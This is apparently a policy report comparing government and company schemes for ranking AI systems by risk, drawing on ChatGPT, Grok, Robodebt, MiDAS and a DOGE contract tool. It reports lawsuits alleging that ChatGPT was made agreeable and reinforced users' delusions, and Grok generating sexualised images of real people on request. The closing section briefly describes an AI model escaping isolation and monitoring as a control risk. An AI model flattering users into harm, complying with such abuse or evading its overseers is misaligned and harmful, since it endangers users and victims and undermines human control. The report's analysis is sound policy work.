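Canada's first register of federal AI systems, published in November 2025, covers more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, ranging from early research to tools in daily use (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). The register is therefore broader than the directive, which excludes research.

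*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries in the register and found that departments deploy 86% of the systems internally. A scheme that reserved its higher tiers for public-facing AI would put all of those internal systems in the bottom tier.

That figure does not measure harm, because the researchers studied departments' descriptions of their systems and did not audit the systems. An internal tool might book meeting rooms or help an officer refuse a visa. Das and colleagues criticise the register for making it hard to tell such uses apart, because its entries cover technical functions and efficiency but include little about the discretion staff exercise, the training they need or how they handle uncertain results. In their view, the entries present AI as "reliable tooling" when some of it contributes to decisions that people should be able to contest.

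### Other governments draw the line elsewhere

The United States also uses decision impact, but with a stricter test. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, classifies a use of AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects rights or safety. High-impact uses need testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight. Agencies can exempt limited pilots.

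A summary that an officer reads along with five other documents is enough to bring a Canadian system into scope. Because the US test includes the word "principal", an American agency could argue that the same summary was only a minor input. The US test is wider in another respect, because it covers actions as well as decisions, and the interests it protects include critical infrastructure and sensitive government information. It could therefore apply to a coding agent that changes the software of a power grid, even though the agent makes no administrative decision about anyone.

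Britain and Australia combine the two triggers. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government bodies to publish a record of any tool that either significantly influences decisions that affect the public or interacts directly with the public. The museum chatbot would need a record because of its audience, and the benefit-scoring tool because of its effect on claimants. The standard does not rank the two triggers because its purpose is disclosure, and publishing a record is a modest burden for a harmless chatbot.

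Australia's policy for the responsible use of AI in government, whose second version took effect in December 2025, uses several criteria to decide which projects need an impact assessment, including the potential for more than insignificant harm, material influence on administrative decisions, and direct interaction with the public or significant effects on it without human review. The last criterion treats human review as a protection. That is reasonable if staff actually check the output, but Canada's reviewers were sceptical of this assumption.

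China's 2023 measures on generative AI rely most heavily on audience because they exempt internal use. They cover a public poetry generator but not a language model that a company uses to rank its own employees for dismissal. The newer rules on human-like services also take the number of users into account. However, China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 gives people rights against automated decisions that significantly affect them, whether or not the public can use the system.

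Ordinary office assistants are the hardest case for all these designs. The UK government's *Mitigating Hidden AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) deals with problems that can build up when an organisation introduces such tools. Staff may check the output poorly, use an assistant for tasks it does badly, or come to depend on it too much. The public never sees the assistant, and no single summary or draft need be a principal basis for any decision, but errors can still get into advice and policy. Canada's directive does not cover AI that supports policy decisions either, although the Secretariat encourages departments to comply voluntarily. A bad analysis of benefit rates could cost more people money than a faulty decision about one claim.

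| Design | Trigger | Role of audience | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Any contribution to an administrative decision about a client | None in the trigger since 2023 | Research systems, policy advice, coding agents |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Principal basis for a significant decision or action | None | Minor inputs to decisions, exempted pilots |
| UK transparency standard | Influence on decisions with public effect, or direct public interaction | One of two triggers | Staff tools with no recognised public effect |
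| Australia's policy | Potential harm, influence on decisions, or public exposure without human review | One of several triggers | Staff tools whose potential harm officials underestimate |
| China's generative AI measures | Offer of a service to the public | Decisive | Purely internal use, however serious its effects |

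## When does a large audience predict harm?

A large audience predicts harm best when small risks add up across many users, or when open access lets in people who mean harm. Much of the evidence on both mechanisms comes from OpenAI's ChatGPT and from Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X.

### A small rate among a billion users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate was also 0.15% for signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap, so the figures cannot be added together.

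NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still used these data in September 2026 for its own estimate that more than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT. By August, OpenAI was reporting more than a billion users, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026). If a billion people used ChatGPT every week and the shares had not changed, about 1.5 million would show signs of suicidal planning and 700,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania. At the same rate, about one person across thirteen offices of fifty users each would show signs of suicidal planning.

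The shares may well have changed. People aged 35 and over now send a larger part of messages than a year ago, and OpenAI warns that its estimates could shift as its methods improve. Rare events are also hard to count. If a detector wrongly flagged one in 1,000 users who were not suicidal, those false positives would make up about two thirds of a measured rate of 0.15%.

Distress among users is also different from harm caused by the chatbot. Some people would be suicidal whether or not they used ChatGPT, and a good reply may help them. The harm depends on how often the replies are bad, which a developer can change without changing the number of users. OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use. At the new rate, the number of users would have to almost triple to bring the total number of bad replies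 back to its old level.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) applies the same multiplication to conversations that could distort a user's view of reality. It found severe potential for this in 0.076% of the conversations it analysed. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would mean about 76,000 such conversations. The rate of actual distortion was lower.

### What the lawsuits add

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact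 on children*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. Florida had already sued in June, and dozens of private suits have been filed. A court has brought a number of the mental-health cases together in one California proceeding (OpenAI, *Update on mental health related work*).

These are allegations, and the number of suits is a poor measure of how often ChatGPT harms people. Among a billion users, some would die by suicide every year even if the chatbot had no influence on anyone. The chatbot's messages to a particular person are much better evidence than the person's use of it. A state also has more reason to sue a company whose product reaches most of its residents than a small company whose product has the same defect.

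The size of ChatGPT's audience affects how many people encounter the alleged defect, excessive agreeableness, but the defect would be just as dangerous to each user of a companion app with 5,000 subscribers. The suits also cover risks that don't depend on mass use. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts hacking agents alongside the harm to children in its headline, and an agent can attack a company without any public audience.

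### How far a small persuasive effect can carry

Political persuasion is easier to study than suicide, because researchers can randomly assign people to a persuasive chatbot or a neutral one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. In text conversations about British policy issues, the AI systems changed people's views more than any of the human groups. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

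Those participants had agreed to talk with a persuader, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Users of an ordinary chatbot mostly talk about other things. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore built their own chatbot and paid 3,160 Americans to use it. For one group, the chatbot argued against each participant's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

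The open conversation moved support for paying everyone $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 1 point. Hidden persuasion could make up for that difference by reaching 21 times as many people.

| Campaign | People on the other side of the issue | Shift | Net number who change sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, small | 10,000 | 21 points | 2,100 |
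| Open, large | 4.8 million | 21 points | About 1 million |
| Hidden, in a mass-market chatbot | 100 million | 1 point | 1 million |

The hidden campaign has the smallest effect per person, but its total effect equals that of an open campaign that holds 4.8 million separate conversations. This is the clearest case for using reach as a proxy. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that exposure to digital content varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure. Where that is true, counting the people exposed is a good way to rank campaigns by total influence.

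But multiplying by 100 million also multiplies the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point shift runs from a 1.6-point loss of support to a 3.7-point gain, so the last row of the table could be anything from 1.6 million supporters lost to 3.7 million gained. On a finer scale that combined three questions, Velez and colleagues did find a statistically significant but very small effect (0.034 standard deviations).

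The number of users is also larger than the number of people exposed. After five weeks, only a third of the participants in the hidden-persuasion group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. Even so, 40% of the group never saw a mention in the eight weeks. A chatbot would have fewer chances to bring up other political subjects. In one week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

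Persuasion can shrink the audience too. Participants in the hidden-persuasion group were more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. The persuasive effect also fades. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI raised agreement by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale immediately after the conversation, but by only 1.9 points five to ten months later. If the 21-point effect in the American experiment faded equally fast, about 3 points would remain.

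An election can still turn a small shift into a large harm. If 1% of all voters switch from no to yes, the gap between the two sides changes by 2 points. That doesn't change the outcome of a referendum decided by 10 points, but it reverses one that no would have won by 1. As the number of users grows, harm of this kind stays close to zero until the shift exceeds the margin, and then it affects everyone in the country.

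Reach also matters because a company that changes its chatbot's instructions can push every relevant conversation in the same direction on the same day, whereas ordinary errors might push one user to the left and another to the right. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. That attempt was too crude to go unnoticed, but Velez and colleagues think outside audits could catch subtler ones, since covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's replies.

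### Grok and the people who misuse an open service

In December 2025, xAI let anyone on X reply to a photograph and ask its chatbot, Grok, to alter it. Grok would then post the result publicly. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women.

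The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* describes a higher estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit. The centre classified 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised and extrapolated to about 3 million of the 4.6 million images from an 11-day period. It also estimated that 23,000 images showed children, based on 101 in the sample. The two totals differ partly because the centre included men and children and covered slightly more days. It also used a broad definition, under which a picture of someone in swimwear could count.

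Open access made this possible but does not explain the timing. X was just as open in the nine days before 31 December, when Grok produced 311,762 images, about a fourteenth as many as during the surge. A new editing feature with weak safeguards set off the surge, along with the publicity that followed when Elon Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. A tier based on audience would have been the same in both periods.

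Reducing the audience did help. On 8 January, X restricted image creation through Grok's public account to paying users, and Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly. Developers apply similar reasoning when they offer a model with strong hacking ability only to selected organisations. However, requiring payment does little to screen out people who intend harm, and about a week later X also stopped the account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. Neither restriction applied to Grok's app and website, where users could continue making such images in private.

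For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected 2 million public Grok conversations from February and March and examined about 50,000 in which Grok had made an image. A language model looked for sexualised images of real people, and a human annotator checked every conversation it flagged, confirming 1,526 cases, or about 3% of those examined. In 57 of these cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, so some may have been consensual.

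The fall from January's 41% or 65% to 3% partly reflects tighter restrictions, but also a much stricter definition. Fontana and colleagues counted a case only if a user explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok complied. They also started with a different sample, so the difference between the figures does not measure how much the abuse declined.

Their most useful finding for a scheme based on audience is that a small share of users produced much of the abuse. The cases came from 839 users, 4.2% of everyone in the sample who had asked for an image. Of these, 170 repeat offenders accounted for more than half the cases, and the nine most active for a fifth, or about 34 cases each. Such people choose which services to use, so their number on a service need not be proportional to its size. Mr. Deepfakes, for example, was a forum dedicated to fake images of real people, and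 its users went there for that purpose. At its peak in 2023, it hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 individuals. A small service that attracts the nine most active offenders may do more damage than a large one that turns them away.

The victims were often not users. In most cases the target was one person, usually a woman, and a photograph already on X was enough to target them. Fontana and colleagues classified nearly a quarter of the targets as private individuals, although their method was often wrong about who was a public figure. Reach here includes the potential abusers and the people who might see the result, but not the people in the pictures.

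### Why public systems dominate the records

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database is a public archive that relies heavily on press coverage. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents in the news. The MIT AI Risk Repository is less suited to studying when a large audience predicts harm, because it mainly catalogues risks that researchers have described, whether or not they have happened.

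Journalists can report only what they or their sources can see. Both large counts of the Grok images in January relied on public posts, so they omitted images that users made in the private app. Access can be poor even on a public platform. Oliver Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into AI-generated sexual images. Outsiders learn about private conversations with ChatGPT largely from what OpenAI publishes, court documents and users who come forward. People harmed by an internal tool may not know that it exists, in which case they cannot report it.

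Suppose public chatbots and internal tools each cause 1,000 serious harms in a year, and the press reports half of the chatbot cases but only 1% of the internal ones. A database would then contain 500 chatbot cases and ten internal ones, so 98% of its entries would concern public systems even though both groups caused the same number of serious harms.

The number of entries is also a poor measure of harm. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) treats about 3 million images as a single incident, while another entry might describe one faulty answer. The summary, which the monitor labels as AI-generated, also calls all 3 million images non-consensual. The figure matches the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate, but that estimate was based on poses, clothing and fluids, which don't show whether the person in an image had agreed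 to it.

Such records are still good evidence that a kind of harm occurs and of how it happens. They show, for example, that a public image generator can cause harm even if most of its users mean well. They can also reveal changes over time in a system whose visibility stays the same, as when Fontana and colleagues found new cases throughout their five-week study. But comparing public and internal systems also requires knowing how many of each are in use and what share of their failures becomes known. Without those facts, a shortage of reports about internal tools is weak evidence that the tools are safe. It is stronger evidence that they rarely cause harms that are hard to hide, such as a fatal accident that the police investigate.

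The bias can also reinforce itself. If a regulator puts public chatbots in a high tier because most recorded incidents involve them, it will inspect chatbots more closely and find more incidents. The next edition of the database will then appear to confirm the choice.

### Popular systems that do little harm

A scheme based on reach would wrongly classify many popular AI systems as high-risk. Spelling checkers, photo sorters and translation apps can have millions of users, but most of their mistakes cause only brief irritation. Placing them in a high tier would use up inspectors' time and deter developers from offering them for free.

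The same problem arises within general chatbots. According to *Who's in Charge?*, software development and similar technical subjects make up the largest share of interactions, around 40%, but carry minimal risk of distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Riskier subjects are less common. OpenAI lists practical guidance, writing and looking up information among the leading uses of ChatGPT. Practical guidance could include advice on both recipes and medicines, though a mistake about a medicine is far more dangerous.

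Suppose two chatbots have the same number of users and each handle 100 million conversations a day. One has the same mix of subjects as the conversations studied in *Who's in Charge?*, so about 76,000 of its conversations a day would have severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. The other only answers programming questions and would have far fewer. Any threshold based on the number of users, including those in EU law, treats the two alike. A companion chatbot with 1 million conversations a day would also have about 76,000 such conversations if its rate were 7.6%, a hundred times that of the first chatbot.

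## Can systems that the public never sees harm many people?

Courts and public inquiries can force an agency to disclose its files, so their figures on harm from internal systems are much better than those in incident databases. Some of the most detailed figures concern Robodebt in Australia, the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands and MiDAS, an unemployment system in Michigan. In all three, a government agency ran software in its back office, and tens or hundreds of thousands of people received demands for money that many of them did not owe.

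Robodebt and MiDAS followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning, so they are poor evidence of how a trained model might fail. They still matter for tiering, because the number of people who use a system doesn't show how many people it can harm, whether it runs on simple arithmetic or a neural network.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt from about July 2015 to November 2019. It was trying to recover welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's banking regulator.

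Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, describes how Robodebt worked. The department took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the fortnightly average with what the person had reported. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. Anyone who did not supply enough information owed a debt, which the government could recover from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

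Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops working and claims a benefit for the other half. She correctly reports no income while claiming. Averaging spreads her A$13,000 over the whole year, at A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she received the benefit. An expert who examined averaging for the later public inquiry wrote in The Conversation that the method assumed steady earnings, which many students and people with irregular hours don't have.

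Robodebt's error rate depends on what counts as an error. In early 2018, Charette wrote in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that more than 20% of recipients had received a notice by mistake or one that greatly overstated their debt. The rate is far higher by the legal standard, because the government has admitted that it had no proper legal basis for any debt that rested only on averaging. According to Beach, the scheme unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of them did owe money, and the settlement has a separate category for people whose recalculated debt was at least as large as the sum the government had taken.

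Early exposure of the scheme had little effect. The summary of *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* recounts that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. A tribunal also repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but the government stopped using it only in November 2019, the month recipients filed a class action. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, later released thousands of documents about what officials had known.

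In 2020 the government decided to cancel all debts based on averaging, and in 2022 it distributed about A$112 million under a first settlement. Claimants were able to reopen the case because of the Commission's documents. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Many people who repaid money can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,750 and an individual assessment, and Beach expects the last payments by the end of July 2028. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them.

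### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax office also paid childcare benefits, and from 2013 it used a machine-learning risk model to choose which applications to check. The model scored each application based on patterns in earlier cases, with Dutch nationality as one of the factors, and officials examined those with the highest scores.

An algorithm explains at most part of the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, although NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) attributes the scandal to one that led to thousands of false accusations. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports from a parliamentary inquiry that, between 2004 and 2019, parents lost their benefits and had to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes over the smallest mistakes. The algorithm did not exist for the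 first nine of those years. It later influenced which parents officials checked, but people made the harsh repayment rule.

The model seems to have no published error rate, and even the number of victims is uncertain. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit scandal compensation plan will go ahead* (2024) reports more than 50,000 wrongly accused parents. It also reports that by January 2024, 68,376 people had applied for compensation and 33,335 had passed a first, light check. That check may have been too light. According to reporting by the newspaper NRC, cited in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the finance ministry paid €30,000 or more each to at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, which would total at least €600 million.

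The broadcaster RTL exposed the affair in 2018, and the government resigned over it in 2021. The benefits agency, Toeslagen, now admits in *Compensation scheme* that it assumed from the start that these parents were probably not entitled to the money. By 2021 the cabinet had set aside €5 billion to make amends, but in 2024 the broadcaster NOS estimated that the total could reach €14 billion. In a trial, one charity's method of calculating losses produced an average of €128,000 per family, on top of other compensation.

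### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS in October 2013. Charette describes reasonable aims for the system: to replace a 30-year-old mainframe, pay only people entitled to benefits, and eliminate the need for more than 400 employees, about a third of the agency's staff.

*Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc.*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, gives the claimants' account of the process. MiDAS spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, the same mistake as in Robodebt. If the result did not match the claim, the software sent a questionnaire, in some cases to an online account the person no longer used. One question asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information. If the claimant answered "yes" or did not reply within ten days, the software automatically made a finding of fraud.

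The claimant then had 30 days to appeal. After that, the agency could recover the benefits, plus a penalty of four times their value, from wages and tax refunds. Kohl calculates in *Automated Stategraft* that someone who had received $10,000 would owe $50,000 before interest. Some people learned of the finding only when the agency took their tax refund.

The most frequently quoted error rate, 93%, comes from an initial state review, as Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports. That review covered 22,427 cases, but Kohl applies the rate to all of the more than 60,000 findings, for which it is probably too high. Charette reports a fuller review that separated the cases by human involvement.

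| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Share wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |
| **All** | **62,784** | **70%** | **About 44,100** |

Lawyers for unemployed people exposed the problem after they noticed a surge in fraud appeals, many of which succeeded. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency ended automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. The purely automatic phase had lasted less than two years, but in little more than its first year, penalties and interest had raised the relevant fund from about $3 million to more than $69 million.

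*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes repossessed cars, foreclosed homes and bankruptcies. Bridge Michigan reported that the state refunded many people and that in January 2024 a judge gave final approval to a further $20 million for about 3,200 of them. The settlement averages $6,250 each before legal fees and covers fewer than a tenth of those wrongly accused. Kohl writes that the agency was still taking money from the wages of some people who had missed the deadline to appeal.

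### A list of contracts for staff to cut

A more recent case involves a language model used for preparatory work. In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia wrote a tool to find dispensable contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). He was a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body set up by the Trump administration. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and interviewed him. He had no experience of health care or government, and finished the first version on his second day in the job.

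The tool sent roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract to an older OpenAI model, with instructions to exclude direct patient care and mark other work as "munchable" if VA staff could do it. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The model valued over a thousand of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica found that the tool also flagged internet connections for VA offices because, according to the model's written justifications, these services were several layers removed from patients and staff could probably provide them.

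In a statement published by ProPublica, the department's press secretary said that decisions followed "careful and methodical multilevel reviews by VA employees", including the specialists responsible for each contract, and that the cancellations would free billions of dollars for care without harming it. Lavingia said that no contract ended without human review and that VA staff corrected the errors in contract values. He also said of the tool, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

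How much harm the tool did is unclear. ProPublica matched at least two dozen flagged contracts with cancellations, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. But the list may not have caused those cancellations. The department had announced 585 cancellations on 3 March, two weeks before Lavingia started, according to a letter that two members of the Senate Committee on Veterans’ Affairs (2025) sent to the VA's inspector general. Their staff counted more than 650 cancelled contracts by the end of May and judged that most supported veterans directly or kept critical operations running. That count covers the whole campaign of cuts and comes from the department's political opponents.

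GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, found errors or missing evidence behind some of the savings DOGE claimed across government, but the contracts it examined in depth came from other departments. Nobody appears to have published a count of the people the tool harmed or an error rate for the final decisions.

### How each trigger would have classified them

A user-count trigger would have put all four systems in the bottom tier. Only staff operated them, and the VA tool initially had one user.

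People received letters and questionnaires from Robodebt and MiDAS, so it is fair to count them as the systems' audience. Even so, Robodebt would fall far below the user thresholds in California and China. Its 433,000 debtors over 52 months come to about 8,300 a month, while California's transparency law starts above 1 million monthly users and China's user-count rule for human-like services starts at 100,000. A duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, with no minimum number of users, might have applied to the MiDAS questionnaires if it covered simple automation. Claimants would then have known that a computer had flagged them, but not what they were suspected of.

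| System | Count of users | Decision impact | Exemption for preparatory work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Bottom tier | High tier, if the rule covers simple automation | No exemption, because silence led to a debt |
| Dutch risk model | Bottom tier | High tier | Exempt if human review is enough, but not if profiling rules out the exemption |
| MiDAS | Bottom tier | High tier, if the rule covers simple automation | No exemption while the software decided alone, a possible claim afterwards |
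| VA contract tool | Bottom tier | Uncertain, because it assessed contracts and not people | Probably exempt if human review is enough |

Decision impact is a much better guide to these systems' risk than audience, although the details of a scheme can still leave some of them out. Canada's directive would cover a program like MiDAS, because the directive applies to fixed rules that replace human judgment. The EU's AI Act probably would not, because it regulates only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Robodebt is better understood as making decisions, since it turned unexplained differences into debts. But its averaging was simple arithmetic, and even a Canadian department might have argued that it was automating only that.

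The Dutch model would be high-risk under the AI Act, which lists public authorities' decisions on benefits. In Canada, its treatment would depend on which agency ran it. The equivalent Canadian office, the Canada Revenue Agency, collects taxes and pays the national child benefit, but the directive does not apply to it. A copy of the Dutch model run there could therefore be exempt.

Triggers based on decisions about people do not easily cover the VA tool. A cancelled maintenance contract may delay a veteran's treatment, but no official has made a decision about that veteran. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include government purchasing. The US memorandum on high-impact AI, issued a few weeks after Lavingia wrote the tool, is broader because it covers effects on safety. But it applies only when the output is a principal basis for the decision, and an agency trying to stay outside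 it would make the same argument the department made about multilevel reviews.

An exemption for preparatory work would matter most for the Dutch model and the VA tool, since officials took the final step in both. The EU's version would not cover the Dutch model, because scoring parents is profiling. A looser exemption for any system that leaves the decision to a human would cover both, and the evidence on such reviews is discouraging. Charette cites an earlier VA system that rated veterans' disabilities and significantly overestimated the benefits due, yet staff overrode only 2% of its 1.4 million ratings. Before Lavingia arrived, when DOGE proposed contracts for cancellation, VA employees sometimes had a few hours to object, and one email limited their justification to 255 characters. A specialist who knows why a hospital needs a contract might be unable to explain it in that space.

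MiDAS after August 2015 is an intermediate case that is hard to classify. The agency added human oversight, so the software's findings could be considered preparation for decisions by staff, but the claimants alleged that staff exercised no more discretion than the computer had.

### Would a higher tier have changed anything?

Critics can reasonably object that these were failures of law and management, and that a tier would have added paperwork for agencies determined to go ahead. Beach's judgment on Robodebt supports them. In late 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might be unlawful, and policy staff warned that the resulting debts might be wrong. The proposal that went to Cabinet omitted averaging and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change. Ministers expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Officials who could leave averaging,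 the scheme's central method, out of a Cabinet proposal could also have left it out of a risk questionnaire.

The Dutch case supports the same conclusion. DutchNews.nl's *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports that a parliamentary committee concluded that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges all had a role in the harm. Strict rules on the model might have reduced the bias in who was checked, but they would not have changed the repayment rule, which ruined families however the office had found them.

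The objection is much weaker for MiDAS, where the ordinary duties of a high tier closely match the system's faults. Testing on real files before launch would have revealed the problem. Since 85% of findings were wrong, a check of 20 cases would have found 17 false accusations on average. A duty to give reasons would have told people what they were accused of, and a human decision might also have helped. With some human involvement, the error rate was 44%, about half the rate for the computer alone, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But 44% is still very high, so human review would have been a poor substitute for fixing the rules.

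Existing law did not clearly impose all of these duties. In the 2023 appeal in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (reproduced by FindLaw), the judges ruled for two MiDAS supervisors because the four remaining claimants could not show that the questionnaires and notices violated clearly established law. Those claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money. Michigan's Supreme Court had by then allowed damages claims against the state in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), but only after almost seven years of dispute. A rule that spells out what a notice must contain is useful when general principles of fairness leave that much room for argument. The state has since banned fraud findings that rest solely on discrepancies a computer identifies.

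A tier could at most have ended Robodebt sooner. Publishing the method at the start would have let tribunals, welfare lawyers and journalists challenge it in 2015 instead of late 2016. If the government had stopped a year earlier, about 100,000 fewer people would have received an unlawful debt, based on the average over the scheme's life, although the rate was higher in some months. By 2017 critics had explained what was wrong, but the department carried on. A tier that left enforcement to the department would not have stopped the scheme then, but an outside body with power to suspend it might have.

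The objection is therefore right about much of the cause, but that doesn't make the choice of tier unimportant. Bad law and bad management existed long before computers, but an overworked fraud unit could harm only a limited number of people each week until automation removed that limit. According to Kohl, MiDAS processed more fraud cases within two years than the agency had handled in either of the two previous decades.

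### Few users and few affected people

Another problem with counting users is that automation can lower the count while raising the risk, as MiDAS shows. If the 400 employees it was meant to replace had instead worked with the software, it would have had 400 more users who might have noticed that something was wrong. A program that decides alone has no users at the moment of decision, so a scheme based on audience would give it the lowest possible score.

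A small number of users is reassuring mainly when the software works only on those users' own material. Six clerks summarising their own meetings can cause limited trouble, but with access to a benefits database they can affect everyone in it. An agency usually knows how many files its software processes, so it could report that figure almost as easily as the number of staff accounts. For Robodebt or MiDAS, the number of files would have been a much better warning than the number of accounts.

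The number of files a system processes can understate how many people it affects. The VA tool processed contracts, but more than 9 million veterans rely on the department for health care. The department's inspector general also found that staff had received AI chat tools without proper oversight, creating risks to patient safety, according to FedScoop. Clinicians use these tools, but mistakes can harm their patients. Claimants' families are even harder to count in advance. The Dutch benefit files were in parents' names, but *Children hurt in tax office benefits scandal will get compensation* (NL Times, 2021) reported that the government expected about 95,000 children to qualify for payments and that social workers had removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes.

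## How do AI companies grade models they use only in-house?

AI companies first managed the risks of their most capable models by controlling the audience. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It published larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. This practice, called staged release, lets a company see what a few users do with a model before many more get access.

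In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking ability, to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software under the Project Glasswing programme. A small audience reduces misuse by outsiders, but it does not limit what a model might do inside the company that built it, where staff have access before any customer.

In a staged release, in-house use is the first and smallest step, which suggests that it needs the least caution. The companies' newer policies are based mostly on a model's capabilities, but in several respects they still require more before a release than before staff start using the model.

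### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). It covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Each category has two levels that a model can reach. "High" means the model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" means it creates a new kind of risk. In cybersecurity, for example, a High model can automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks for them without human help.

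At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development whether or not it plans a release, so audience is irrelevant. At the High level, the requirements depend partly on audience. A model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon needs security controls from the start, but it needs safeguards against misuse only before external deployment.

Cybersecurity is the only category in which the High level requires specific safeguards for in-house use. OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment before it deploys a model at that level internally on a large scale, because a model that can break through isolation and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk.

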